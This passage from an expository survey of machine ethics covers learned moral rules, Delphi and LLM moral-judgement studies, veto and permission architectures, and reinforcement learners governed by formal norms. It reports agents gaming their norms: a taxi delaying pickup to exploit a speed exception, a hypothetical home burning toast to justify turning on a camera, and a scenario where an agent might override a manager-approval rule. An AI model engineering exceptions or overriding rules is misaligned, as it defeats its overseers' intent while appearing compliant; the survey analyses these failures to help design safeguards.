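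ARIA instead searches for the graph with the fewest errors. If 90 out of 100 people give one verdict in a situation and 10 give the opposite, it will normally choose a graph that gives the majority's verdict. This makes it robust to occasional mistakes, but it also treats a principled minority as noise, and the finished graph does not record the minority's view.

In GRACE, the Moral Advisor has the final say, and Jahn and colleagues accept that the quality of the reason theory depends on the quality of the advisor's feedback. If the advisor is a committee, and one member ranks reporting above privacy while another ranks privacy above reporting, the priorities form a cycle. An automatic check can detect the cycle but can't determine which member was right.

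*Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions* (Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues, 2025) avoids ranking the principles. It gives weights only to facts about the situation, such as how serious a risk is. A program then finds the possible resolutions of a conflict and how strong an objection each one overrides, and the user decides how much she is willing to override. The method can accommodate people who rank the principles differently, as long as one of them is available to choose.

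Judges who agree can still be wrong. The Moral Machine data record what people chose, and reproducing those choices in a program does not show that they were right. The business ethicist Thomas Donaldson and his co-authors object to deriving what ought to happen from what does happen. They propose starting with ethical principles stated in logic and deriving *test propositions* from them, which observation can confirm or refute. Designers would use data to help determine whether an action satisfies a principle, but not to choose the principle. They would still have to defend their choice of principles, as they do when they write an encoding by hand.

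A bias that all the trainers share can pass every consistency check. Suppose that all the residents who train a home value the family's privacy more than the lodger's. Their verdicts agree, so the program learns a coherent set of rules that lets the home record the lodger more often. An engineer can test for this bias by checking whether replacing "lodger" with "family member" ever changes a verdict. But if the rules mention only which bedroom a person sleeps in, and the lodger sleeps in the attic, the replacement changes no verdict and the home continues to record her more often.

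## Letting a learned model give the moral verdict

GenEth, ARIA and GRACE all turn people's judgements into rules, so they assume a finite list of rules can capture those judgements. Moral particularists think it can't. If they are right, a designer might do better to describe each situation to a trained model and ask whether an action is acceptable. The designer would then use logic only to limit what the home does with the answer.

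### Particularism and Horty's reply

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, starts from the holist view of reasons and stresses that a fact can even be a reason for an action in one case and against it in another. Suppose a smart home detects somebody in the spare bedroom at night. This is a reason to turn on the room's camera if the family isn't expecting anyone, but a reason to keep it off if a guest is staying. Dancy infers that no finite list of principles can settle every case, because any fact that a principle relies on may count differently in the next one.

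Holism and the rejection of principles are separate claims, however, and some philosophers accept one without the other. John Horty, whose default rules GRACE uses, examines Dancy's step from the first to the second in *Reasons as Defaults* (2007). His logic includes rules that take another rule out of consideration. Three rules of this type would cover the bedroom:

- δ₁: if somebody is in the room, turn the camera on.
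- δ₂: if a guest is staying, disregard δ₁.
- δ₃: if somebody is in the room and a guest is staying, keep the camera off.

The second rule stops the person's presence from being a reason to turn the camera on at all, whereas a rule with higher priority would only outweigh δ₁. Horty also lets default rules determine the priorities between other rules, so the ranking can change with the context. A finite list of rules can therefore represent a fact that counts for an action in one context and against it in another, so holism alone does not show that rules must fail.

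The reply shows that rules can represent an exception once somebody has noticed it, but not that the list of exceptions ever ends. If the guest has collapsed, the home needs another rule, and the logic would not have produced it.

It also leaves open which facts could matter. If any fact can be a reason in a suitable context, pain and the colour of someone's shoelaces seem to have the same moral standing. Some particularists answer that pain is a reason by default and shoelace colour is not. *Turning on Default Reasons* argues that nearly all ways to draw this distinction are either implausible or too weak to solve the problem. In practice, a reasoner with a fixed list of facts excludes shoelace colour in advance, whereas a model that reads a whole description may let it affect the verdict.

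### Delphi

*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a language model with 11 billion parameters trained on the Commonsense Norm Bank. The bank contains 1.7 million judgements about short everyday situations, mostly from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Delphi labels an action as good, discretionary or bad and adds a brief comment. It classes killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. Someone writing rules would have to anticipate the exception for saving a child and word it so that it doesn't also cover pleasing a child.

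On unseen examples from the Norm Bank, Delphi agreed with crowdworkers 92.8% of the time. GPT-4 reached 79.5% without worked examples, and the older GPT-3 reached 82.8% with them. Delphi had an advantage because it was trained on other data from the Norm Bank, and both GPT models are now several generations old.

*A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), a response to an earlier version of the work, objects that the Norm Bank mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi's verdict that it is bad to drink soy milk if you are allergic to soy is medical advice, and its verdict that Mormons shouldn't drink coffee is a religious rule. Jiang and colleagues included such cases deliberately, because they see no coherent boundary between moral norms and social conventions. A second objection, which is harder to answer, is that nobody knows what a representative sample of moral situations would look like.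 The 92.8% figure applies to a smart home only if its situations resemble those in the Norm Bank, and the unusual situations that hand-written rules fail to handle probably don't.

To measure bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups, in sentences such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of these 8,094 statements, or about 105. For groups defined by wealth or class, the figure was 6.07%. With the wording "should have the right", Delphi rejected only 0.2% of the statements, so some of the original errors may come from treating the sentences as claims about how the world is. The remaining errors still affected homeless people and North Koreans. Further training on 78,131 queries from Delphi's public demonstration, with answers checked by crowdworkers, reduced the overall rate to 0.7% and the rate for "should" statements to 0.1%.

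### Adding rules to Delphi

Jiang and colleagues also built a hybrid that combines Delphi with ten principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". It judges an action in four steps:

1. It generates paraphrases of the description and splits it into parts. "Shooting a bear to save your child" contains "shooting a bear" and "save your child".
2. It collects a verdict from Delphi on each paraphrase and part, and further verdicts from the principles. A second learned model supplies likely consequences, which help to decide whether a principle applies.
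3. It connects verdicts that conflict logically, for example when two paraphrases of one action receive different labels.
4. A solver looks for the verdicts that fit together best, discards the inconsistent ones, and derives a final judgement.

The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on deliberately difficult cases from the public demonstration, such as attempts to justify genocide by its benefits, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. A person can inspect the graph to see which verdicts produced the result. Jahn and colleagues cite the hybrid as evidence that combining rules with learning is feasible.

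The principles are not prohibitions, though, because the solver weighs the verdict from "do not kill" together with all the others, which can outweigh it. This is sensible for the bear, but it means that we cannot prove from the principles that the system never approves of killing. The hybrid improves verdicts on average, but such a proof would need a limit that holds whatever the verdict is.

### Rewording the same case

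A designer who used a current language model instead of Delphi would need to know whether the model's verdicts depend on the situation or on how somebody describes it. Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026), in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, tested nine frontier models as agents in three simulated jobs. In one, the agent provides technical support for a smart-home company and must flag customers whose plan does not suit their needs. The agent has to decide whether to recommend a more expensive plan to a confused elderly customer who might benefit from it but earlier declined an upgrade because of her budget.

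The researchers wrote five versions of each scenario with the same facts in different words, and five levels of severity. For the upgrade, the price rose from a trivial fee to half the customer's monthly pension. They ran each of the 25 combinations 100 times per model and looked for several signs of a coherent policy:

- Rewording should not change how often the agent acts.
- As the price rises, the agent may change its decision at some point but should not go back and forth.
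- Repeated runs of an identical case should mostly give the same decision.
- If everyone affected prefers an option and every authority permits it, the agent should take it.

These conditions do not assume that either decision is right. No model met them across all three jobs. In the worst case, which was not typical, rewording alone changed how often an agent acted by 99 percentage points. With 100 runs per version, chance would usually change the rate by only a few points, so this agent's decision depended almost entirely on the wording.

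*How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) reports more reassuring results. It compared five recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with and without extended reasoning. Each configuration gave both paraphrases the same verdict in at least nine of ten pairs. With only ten pairs, the margin of error is about 20 percentage points.

The largest of these studies, *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), suggests how both findings could be true. It took 2,939 real disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, altered each in eleven ways, and collected 129,156 verdicts from four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Small edits, such as changing the weather, altered 7.5% of verdicts. That is no more than the models' ordinary inconsistency, since their verdicts varied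 on 4–13% of unaltered disputes. Retelling the story from another point of view altered 24.3% of verdicts. Some of these changes in verdict may be reasonable, because a first-person account reveals something about the narrator.

Verdicts changed most often in morally ambiguous cases, and Libert and colleagues chose scenarios in which both options were defensible. Models therefore seem fairly stable only on clear cases. This weakens the argument for using them, because clear cases are also the easiest to cover with hand-written rules.

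The format of the question matters even more than the story. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its explanation before its verdict, where the instructions appeared, and whether it had to choose from fixed answers. Only 67.6% of verdicts matched between two formats with fixed answers, and 35.7% matched across all three formats. *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025), which covered 14 models and 27 dilemmas, also found that prompts and requests for explanations often affected behaviour more than the model's architecture did.

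A smart home could avoid much of this variation by always using the same format and template for its descriptions. Its verdicts would then be more consistent, but another equally reasonable template might have led to different ones. The engineer who chose the template would have settled some moral questions without knowing it.

### Whether stated reasons drive the verdict

Language models can explain their verdicts, which might give engineers something to check. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) examined such explanations in more than 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. They used other language models to sort the explanations into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to applying universal principles. The two highest stages accounted for 86% of responses, compared with about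 20% for people.

Explanations and choices usually matched, with an association of 0.61 on a scale from 0 (no relationship) to 1 (a perfect one). Some mid-sized models, however, gave lofty explanations for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. They call this moral decoupling, and suggest that the models learned the language of mature moral reasoning in training, but not the reasoning itself.

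Neither result shows whether the reasons produce the verdict. A model that chose its verdict first and then wrote an explanation to fit would also show a strong association between the two. Decoupling is also hard to interpret, because Kohlberg's stages classify arguments, and people can defend the same action with arguments from several stages. Kasat and colleagues accept that observing behaviour cannot establish the mechanism, and that the models used as judges may have favoured the style of language that training encourages.

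*Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (2025) reports that, in dilemmas about unavoidable car crashes, more capable models appealed more often to duties when the two groups were of equal size and to outcomes when one was larger. This result is just as hard to interpret. The models may have accounted for group size, which matters only when it differs between the groups, or they may have produced whichever justification fit the choice.

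Engineers therefore shouldn't treat a sound explanation as evidence that the next verdict will be sound. They could have the home act only on conclusions that a theorem prover derives from the model's reasons. The model would then supply facts and rules rather than the verdict, as in the earlier work on translating text into logic.

### What a proof can still establish

If the verdict is unreliable and the explanation cannot show that it is right, the remaining option is to limit the verdict's effect. Let P be the set of actions the verified reasoner permits, given the home's beliefs, and V the set the learned model accepts. Suppose engineers have proved that P never includes switching the lights off when the home believes that there is a fire and that it is dark. Suppose also that evacuation is the only action in P whenever the home believes there is a fire.

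| Role of the learned model | The home chooses from | Can it switch the lights off in a fire at night? | Does it attempt an evacuation in a fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | P | No | Yes |
| It can veto actions | P ∩ V | No | Only if the model accepts evacuation |
| It can veto actions, unless none would remain | P ∩ V, or P if P ∩ V is empty | No | Yes |
| It can add actions | P ∪ V | Yes, if the model accepts it | Depends on how the home chooses |

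With a veto, the prohibition still holds because everything in P ∩ V is also in P. This is true even if the model is biased, inconsistent or controlled by an attacker. The argument does not cover actions that the home takes without checking them against P, such as Juno's "do nothing".

It also covers only prohibitions that engineers have proved about the permitted set. A proof about the action the agent *selects* may no longer hold once the learned model can veto actions. Suppose there is a fire, the children are noisy, and a parent wants to wrap presents. Juno's Kantian reasoner may permit both evacuation and turning on the games console, and the utilitarian tie-breaker selects evacuation. A model checker could confirm that this agent never turns on the console during a fire. But if the learned model vetoes evacuation, the console may be the next-best permitted action, and the agent would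 then turn it on during the fire.

An obligation is more fragile. If the model rejects evacuation, perhaps because the description mentions a sleeping child and a toaster, P ∩ V is empty and Juno does nothing. The evacuation property then requires an extra assumption:

□( B(fire) ⇒ ◇( B(fire) ∧ evacuate ∈ V ) ).

The property requires that whenever the home believes there is a fire, the model accepts evacuation at some point while the home still believes it. Nobody can prove this about a model whose verdicts change with the wording of the description. Asking the model again may not help, because it may give the same answer to the same description each time.

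The designer could have the home ignore a veto that would leave it with no permitted action. This restores the evacuation property, but only because evacuation was the sole action in P. If P also contained turning on the lights, the model could veto only evacuation, and the home would turn on the lights without evacuating anyone. When an obligation applies, the reasoner must therefore remove every alternative to the obligatory action from P. The learned model then has no influence during a fire, and can affect the home's behaviour only where the rules leave a choice.

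### When the model can add permissions

If the model can add actions to the permitted set, the prohibition can fail as well. Suppose there is a fire at night and the description emphasises that the residents are asleep and electricity is expensive. If the model accepts switching the lights off, that action joins P ∪ V and the home may perform it. The model might also accept letting the residents sleep, which puts the obligation to evacuate at risk. The home still evacuates if it uses its verified utilities to choose between evacuating the residents and letting them sleep, but nothing is guaranteed if the learned model makes that choice.

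Unlike a veto, this arrangement can permit an action that the rules forbid. In a fire, the home that followed the principle of double effect permitted no action, so P was empty and no veto could have helped. With a model that accepted turning on the lights and evacuating, the residents would have got out. Particularists have such cases in mind when they say that situations will eventually arise that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

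A designer can keep part of this advantage by listing a set H of actions that the model can never add in the current situation. The home then chooses from every action in P or V except those in H, written (P ∪ V) \ H. Prohibitions on the actions in H still hold, for the same reason as with a veto. Someone must still decide what belongs in H, and an overly strict entry would make the home refuse to evacuate again.

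The arrangements also differ in how much a manipulative person can gain. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that adding a sentence about what other people thought of the dispute shifted verdicts systematically. If the model can only veto, adding such a sentence to a request can at most remove a veto, and the home still chooses from P. If the model can add permissions, the sentence could lead it to permit an action that the rules forbid.

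An engineer can recover full verification in either arrangement by collecting the verdicts in advance. If the template describes each situation by ten yes-or-no facts, it can produce only 1,024 descriptions. The engineer could obtain a verdict on every action for every description, store the answers, and model-check the stored table in place of the language model. However, the home could then no longer respond to anything outside the ten facts, and the particularist wanted a learned model so that it could.

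### Which requirements suit each arrangement

A veto suits requirements that the home can meet by refraining from an action, such as recording a guest or deceiving a resident. For the smart-home upgrade, explicit rules could permit a recommendation only when the customer's plan doesn't meet her needs, and the learned model could block the sale if she seemed confused. If the veto were mistaken, the company would lose a sale and the customer would be left with a worse plan, but the veto could not make the agent sell her something that the rules forbid.

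Duties to act, such as evacuating people or calling an ambulance, should not depend on the model's verdict. The model can still help decide how the home performs them, for instance by choosing whichever of two permitted announcements is less likely to frighten a child.

Requirements of equal treatment are a problem for both arrangements because they compare two situations instead of forbidding or requiring a single action. Suppose the rules allow the home to record the lodger and the family under the same conditions. If the learned model vetoes recordings of the family more often, the home records the lodger more, even though the rules permit every recording. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, changing only demographic details altered DeepSeek-V3.1's verdict in three of ten cases without extended reasoning and in one of ten with it. A proof about the set of permitted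 actions cannot reveal such differences, so engineers would have to test the model for them directly.

Letting a learned model add permissions is reasonable when a rule has many exceptions and mistakes are minor and reversible. A home might normally keep quiet at night but let the model approve soft music for a crying baby. Adding permissions is much riskier when the rule protects against serious harm. In another scenario that Libert and colleagues tested, an agent detects a leak at a chemical plant. An engineer asks it to intervene, but its instructions forbid this without a manager's approval. If the model could add permissions, it might let the agent prevent a spill, or it might override the rule because of how somebody worded the report. A designer could instead have the model's verdict trigger an urgent request to the manager. This keeps the prohibition intact, but it prevents the spill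 only if the manager answers in time.

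## Holding a learning agent to formal norms

After a home's rules have narrowed its options, it still has to choose among them. A designer may want it to learn how to choose through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a reward. Such an agent ignores norms unless someone builds them in, so a home rewarded for every hour of video would learn to record its guests. Researchers therefore pair the agent with a formal component that blocks forbidden actions, penalizes them, or limits which plans the agent may follow.

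### States, labels and expected reward

Researchers usually describe the agent's world as a *Markov decision process*, which consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability P(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, and a reward R(s, a). A *labelled* Markov decision process also specifies which propositions are true in each state, such as "fire" or "guest in the bedroom". Norms are written in terms of these propositions, so the labels link the norms to the states in which the agent learns to act.

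Most of the agents below use Q-learning. The agent stores a number Q(s, a) for each state and action, which estimates the total reward that will follow. After each step it corrects the estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ R(s, a) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here α sets the size of the correction, γ makes later rewards count for less, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state. Suppose the estimate is 10, the action earns 4, and the best action in the next state has an estimate of 20. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the new estimate is 10 + 0.1 × (4 + 18 − 10) = 11.2. The estimate rises because the action leads to a valuable state. Over many repetitions, value spreads backwards from rewarding states to the actions that lead to them.

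### The normative supervisor

*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (Neufeld, 2022) uses a theorem prover to determine which actions the norms forbid. Neufeld, Agata Ciabattoni and two others had introduced this *normative supervisor* a year earlier. It uses defeasible deontic logic, which suits norms with exceptions because one rule can block the conclusion of another.

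For example, a car must not proceed at a red light but may turn right if it is safe. The prover also needs *constitutive norms*, which define what counts as what. Turning right counts as proceeding, and moving within a metre of another object counts as unsafe. Without the first definition, the permission to turn right would be logically unrelated to the ban on proceeding.

At each step, the supervisor turns the labels of the current state into facts, adds the norms and a rule that the agent can take only one action at a time, and runs the prover. It needs no model of how the world will change. It can use the result as a filter, which removes forbidden actions before the agent chooses, much as GRACE's Guard does. Alternatively, it can let the agent act and add a second reward for violations:

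R_V(s, a) = −1 if the norms forbid a in state s, and 0 otherwise.

The agent then learns two estimates, Q_R for task reward and Q_V for violations. Neufeld tested two ways to combine them. One adds them, with a weight on Q_V. The other ranks actions by Q_V first and uses Q_R only to break ties.

Neufeld proves that, with a suitable weight or with the strict ranking, the best policy is *ethical*, which here means that no other policy has a lower expected total of violations. An ethical policy may therefore still violate norms. Doubling every punishment doubles every total, so the size of the punishment doesn't affect which policies are ethical, but a designer using a weighted sum still has to find a large enough weight.

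The test used a small version of the arcade game Pac-Man, with one ghost that moved at random. After swallowing a power pellet, Pac-Man can eat the ghost for 200 points. The norms required Pac-Man to be benevolent, and stated that eating a ghost counts as eating a person, which is not benevolent. The agents trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000 more.

| Agent | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
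|---|---|---|---|
| No norms | 68.5% | 441.71 | 0.851 |
| Filter only | 46.6% | 25.22 | 0 |
| Punishment only | 82.0% | 433.74 | 0.142 |
| Punishment and filter | 86.3% | 448.23 | 0.001 |

The filter alone kept the Pac-Man agent from eating ghosts, but the agent played badly because it had trained without the filter. Neufeld compares this to a car that detects a ban on crossing private land only when it gets there, and has to turn back.

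Agents trained with punishment alone still ate about one ghost every seven games. Most of these violations were avoidable, since adding the filter almost eliminated them and also raised the score. The punished agents were therefore not ethical in the formal sense. The proof applies to the best possible policy, which the agents had not learned after 9,000 games of training.

In a larger maze with two ghosts, the punished agent ate 34 ghosts in 1,000 games and the filtered agent ate 43, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Combining the two methods reduced the number to 21. For this maze, Neufeld replaced the table of Q-values with a formula that estimates them from a few features. When the strict ranking was used with this formula, Pac-Man stayed in his starting position, where he ran no risk of violating a norm.

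### Shields and constrained planning

A filter of this kind considers only the current step. In the larger maze, Pac-Man can move legally into a corridor where two edible ghosts trap him, so that he has to eat one of them. A *shield* can prevent this by looking ahead. According to Neufeld, Alshiekh and colleagues (2018) and Jansen and colleagues (2020) construct shields from temporal-logic specifications and a simplified model of the environment. In outline, such a calculation works as follows:

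1. Start with the set of all states in which no norm is violated.
2. Remove every state in which each available action might lead out of the set.
3. Repeat the second step until no more states drop out.
4. In each remaining state, allow only the actions that are certain to stay in the set.

The calculation removes the trapped position, then any position from which a ghost's random move could make the trap unavoidable. An agent that starts in one of the remaining positions always stays within them, whatever it has learned, if the model covers everything that can happen. With enough random movement, few or no positions may remain. Probabilistic shields therefore allow an action if its risk is low enough, and so no longer rule out violations altogether.

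A planner can instead build the moral requirement into its search for a policy. Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, look for the policy π that solves

maximise V(π) subject to ρ(π),

where V(π) is the expected reward and ρ is a *moral principle* that every policy either satisfies or fails. One version of ρ bans certain states outright. Another adds up the expected penalties for neglected duties and requires the total to stay below a tolerance. In a third, the policy may only take actions that a moral exemplar took in the same state.

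They tested the method on a simulated car crossing a city and measured the *price of morality*, the value lost compared with a car that ignores ethics. A ban on speeding reduced the value by 15–20%, depending on the journey. Adding a ban on driving at normal speed in heavy pedestrian traffic raised the loss to 21–28%. When the car had to imitate trajectories that avoided highways and places full of students, one journey lost 94% of its value.

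In a small user study, seven planning and robotics experts had to limit how often a car drove too fast for the conditions. When they specified duties and a tolerance, every resulting policy was optimal and met the requirement, and the work took 24 minutes on average. When they adjusted the car's rewards instead, most policies were too slow or violated the requirement, and the work took 45 minutes on average. However, the requirement limited the expected number of violations to one, so a car could meet it by committing none on half its journeys and two on the other half.

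| Mechanism | Guarantee | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | No forbidden action while a permitted one is available | Correct labels for the current state |
| Punishment | Fewest expected violations, if training finds the best policy | Correct labels during training, and enough training |
| Shield | No violation from a safe starting state | Correct labels and a model of what can happen |
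| Constrained planning | The policy satisfies the moral principle, in some versions only on average | Correct labels and a model with accurate probabilities |

### Letting stakeholders argue about exceptions

All four mechanisms require a decision on whether an exception applies, and people may disagree about that. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* proposes an architecture, π-NoCCHIO, that decides this through an exchange of arguments between models of the stakeholders, which Alcaraz calls *avatars*. Designers can write the arguments by hand or extract them from past decisions with ARIA.

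In his example, an autonomous taxi must follow a norm against stopping on the road. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis may stop to pick up passengers. The law enforcement avatar replies that this exception does not apply when there is a parking space nearby. If the taxi stops on the road next to an almost empty car park, the reply defeats the exception, so the norm applies and the taxi receives −1 for a violation.

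The taxi learns Q_R and Q_V and ranks actions by violations first. Suppose a customer is waiting beside the road, a car park is nearby, and the speed limit is 50 km/h. The first two columns of numbers below come from the thesis. The other two show what would happen if the designer instead subtracted a penalty for each expected violation from the reward.

| Action | Q_R | Q_V | Reward with a penalty of 30 | Reward with a penalty of 50 |
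|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 | 70 | 50 |
| Drive at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Drive at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| Drive at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 | 50 | 30 |

The strict ranking first discards two options, stopping and driving at 70 km/h, then selects 50 km/h because it has the higher reward of the remaining two. A penalty of 50 gives the same result, but with a penalty of 30 the taxi stops illegally. Any penalty below 40 is too small here, and another customer might bring a higher reward and so require a larger penalty. A penalty therefore still allows the violation when the reward is high enough, while a filter or shield removes the option regardless of its reward.

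Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation would work even worse. Violating a norm would raise a reward of −10 to 0, and a second violation would bring no further penalty.

Strict ranking can be too cautious, since an agent will give up a large reward to avoid a tiny risk of a violation. Alcaraz therefore also tested a version with a tolerance δ, which keeps every action whose Q_V is within δ of the best. The tolerance also prevents small errors in the estimates from determining which action the agent chooses. But the agent applies it again at every step, so a δ of 1 does not limit the agent to one violation per journey.

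He trained both versions for two million steps on a ten-by-ten grid, where a taxi had to collect a passenger and deliver them without speeding, stopping illegally or driving on the pavement. The strict taxi learned to avoid violations and scored 77 out of a possible 79. It lost two points by taking a step back before picking up its passenger, because it could not tell exactly when morning would end. In a variant where an operator sometimes imposed the speed limit despite an exception, it learned to obey the operator. On a map with a shortcut across the pavement, the strict taxi stayed on the road, while the one with a tolerance of 1 took the shortcut.

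In another variant, the taxi lost no points for time spent without a passenger. The speed limit had an exception for taxis that were running late, which applied in the evening with a passenger on board. The taxi delayed its pickup until the evening so that it could drive fast under this exception, and it achieved the maximum score of 140.5 with no violations.

### Norm avoidance

Alcaraz calls this behaviour *norm avoidance*. The agent brings about the exception to a norm so that it can do what the norm forbids. His main example is a Pac-Man that must not eat ghosts, but may eat an orange ghost next to it in self-defence. Eating ghosts still earns points, so the agent has a reason to seek out orange ghosts. Alcaraz compares this to reports that people adopted dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed outside.

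The incentive arises from the rule for updating Q-values. Under an unconditional ban, standing next to an orange ghost has no special value. The exception makes a high-reward action legal there, which raises the value of that position, and training then passes this value back to the moves that lead to it. If eating a ghost earns 200 points and each step loses one, a ten-step detour is well worthwhile. Ranking violations above reward does not help, because neither the detour nor eating the ghost is a violation. Both have a Q_V of 0, so the agent chooses by reward.

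The same could happen in a smart home that must keep the bedroom camera off unless there is smoke. If the agent running the home were rewarded for recording video and also controlled the toaster, it could learn to burn toast so that the smoke would permit it to turn on the camera.

A proof of compliance would not reveal the problem. An engineer might ask a model checker to verify

□( camera on → smoke ),

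and the property would hold in every run, including those in which the home made the smoke itself. The formula states when the camera may be on but not how the smoke came about. The search used for Juno could not represent the problem at all, because actions in its artificial environment had no effect on later percepts. An engineer would need a model in which running the toaster can cause smoke, and a property that distinguishes smoke caused by the home from other smoke.

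### Defining responsibility for an exception

To make this distinction, Alcaraz separates *non-compliance*, which is acting against a norm whether or not an exception applies, from *violation*, which is acting against a norm that is still in force. Norm avoidance is a kind of non-compliance without violation. The definition allows two excuses for acting against a norm that an exception has defeated:

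- An outside cause created the exception, and the agent has no fully compliant route to its goal.
- The exception arose on a compliant route to one of the agent's goals, and no other compliant route would have kept the norm in force.

Under the definition as printed, a step counts as norm avoidance if either excuse is missing. Driving on the pavement because an obstacle blocks the only road would then count as norm avoidance. Alcaraz classes that behaviour as correct in his tests, so one excuse is presumably enough.

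The agent also learns an estimate Q_D(s, a), which is lower the more likely action a is to lead to the norm's defeat. It is *responsible* for the defeat if it takes action a when some other action x satisfies

Q_D(s, x) > Q_D(s, a).

If turning left gives Pac-Man a 90% chance of ending up next to an orange ghost and turning right gives a 10% chance, the values are about −0.9 and −0.1, so turning left makes him responsible. He would also be responsible if turning left raised the chance by only one percentage point. Under this definition, a home that cooked dinner would be responsible for an accidental kitchen fire, because cooking would slightly raise the chance of smoke.

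Alcaraz proposes three methods that use this notion. Each ranks several objectives and uses a lower-ranked objective only to choose between actions that tie on all the higher-ranked ones.

| Method | Objectives, in order |
|---|---|
| Lex | Avoid violations; avoid acting against norms that the agent itself defeated; maximise reward |
| Lex-C | Avoid violations; avoid acting against norms that the agent itself defeated; reach goals; comply with norms even when defeated; maximise reward |
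| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but excuse an agent that defeated the norm while pursuing a listed goal by a route on which it expected to comply |

Under Lex, Pac-Man would have to leave the orange ghost alone if he had sought it out. If the home started a fire by cooking dinner, it would also have to keep its camera off during the fire, unless another norm required the camera. Lex-O could allow the camera if dinner was among the home's listed goals.

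### Six test cases

The test cases vary who defeated the norm, whether a compliant route exists, and whether a second goal gives the agent a legitimate reason to defeat the norm. The table shows which methods behave as Alcaraz thinks they should.

| Case | Desired behaviour | Reward only | Lex | Lex-C | Lex-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. An obstacle blocks the only road | Drive on the pavement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
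| 2. An obstacle blocks the road, but there is a longer route | Take the longer route | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3. A household may buy cheap energy only if it has used less than it needs | Use the normal amount and buy nothing | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 4. The household uses less because it shares energy with neighbours | Share, then buy | No | No | No | Yes |
| 5. A tram may speed only when late, and could wait for extra passengers | Leave on time | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
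| 6. Waiting at a very busy stop serves a second goal | Wait, then keep to the speed limit and shorten the next stop | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Lex fails the second case because the car did not cause the obstacle, so nothing ranks above its reward for taking the quicker route. Lex-C solves this by adding a preference for compliant routes. Both fail the fourth case because the household created the exception through its generosity and is therefore responsible for it. Alcaraz notes that anyone who thinks the household should not buy energy in that case can use Lex-C, which by that standard gets all six cases right.

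These results show that the methods implement the definition in six tiny worlds without chance events, but not that an agent could learn reliable estimates of responsibility in a house. Lex-C and Lex-O also require somebody to label the states in which the agent reaches a goal, while Lex does not.

Another weakness of Lex-O is that it infers a legitimate motive from the list of goals. If "share energy with neighbours" is on the list, a household that shares only to gain access to cheap energy gets the same excuse as a generous one. As printed, Lex-O also doesn't tie the excuse to a particular norm, so a legitimate step towards one goal could excuse the later misuse of an unrelated exception. This second problem cannot show up in the six cases because each contains only one norm.

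Alcaraz suggests that future work study agents' intentions explicitly, and warns that several agents might defeat each other's norms. For example, one device could defeat the norm by making the smoke while another acted against it by running the camera, so neither device would have done both.

### When every action violates a norm

Sometimes no compliant action is left, which Alcaraz calls a *normative deadlock*. Suppose a fire breaks out while a child is alone in the house. One norm requires the home to unlock the front door for an evacuation, and another forbids it to unlock the door while the child is alone. A plain filter removes both options. The normative supervisor instead scores each action by how much of the normative system it violates and recommends the one that violates least.

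Scoring only helps if the scores reflect how important each norm is. The basic version of π-NoCCHIO treats all norms as equally important and minimises the number of violations. Unlocking the door and keeping it locked would each count as one violation, so the agent would choose whichever earned more reward. If an open door let heat escape and reduced the home's reward, the home would keep the child inside. Alcaraz points out that a designer can prevent such outcomes by giving the norms weights or a strict order.

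Hatschka, Ciabattoni and Eiter (2023), in *Deontic Paradoxes in ASP with Weak Constraints*, build the order into the logic. They use answer set programming, in which a solver searches for sets of conclusions that satisfy a list of rules. The solver may break rules called weak constraints, but each violation carries a penalty at a given level, and the solver minimises penalties at the highest level before considering lower ones. In one example, a woman has promised to meet a friend for dinner, but her child needs to go to hospital. The duty to the child is at level 3 and the promise at level 2, so the solver concludes that she should help the child. They also used the method to filter Pac-Man's actions, and report that he performed about as well as with an earlier supervisor, with ethically preferable results.

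Their method also handles *contrary-to-duty obligations*, which apply only after another norm has been violated. Suppose a home must stay silent at night, and any sound it does make must be soft. Neufeld acknowledges that the punishing supervisor would treat speaking softly and shouting alike, because the duty of silence forbids both. Writing the second duty as an exception that allows soft sounds would create an opportunity for norm avoidance, because speaking softly would no longer violate anything, and an agent with a reason to speak would do so all night.

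It is better still to avoid the deadlock, which an agent that learns Q_V can do because the later violation lowers the value of the steps that lead to it. But discounting weakens this effect. With γ = 0.99, a violation 100 steps away counts only 0.37 times as much as an immediate one, so the agent would prefer two violations that far away to one now. Alcaraz therefore recommends γ = 1 for violations when runs have a limited length.

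Planning can reveal before deployment that no policy satisfies the system's moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues call such a system *unrealizable* and advise the developer to reconsider its moral implications. As printed, their principle for forbidden states applies to every state, so a single state where every action could lead to a forbidden one makes the system unrealizable, even if the car would never enter that state. The constraint their planner uses covers only states that the policy visits, which seems more sensible.

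### Wrong labels and wrong models

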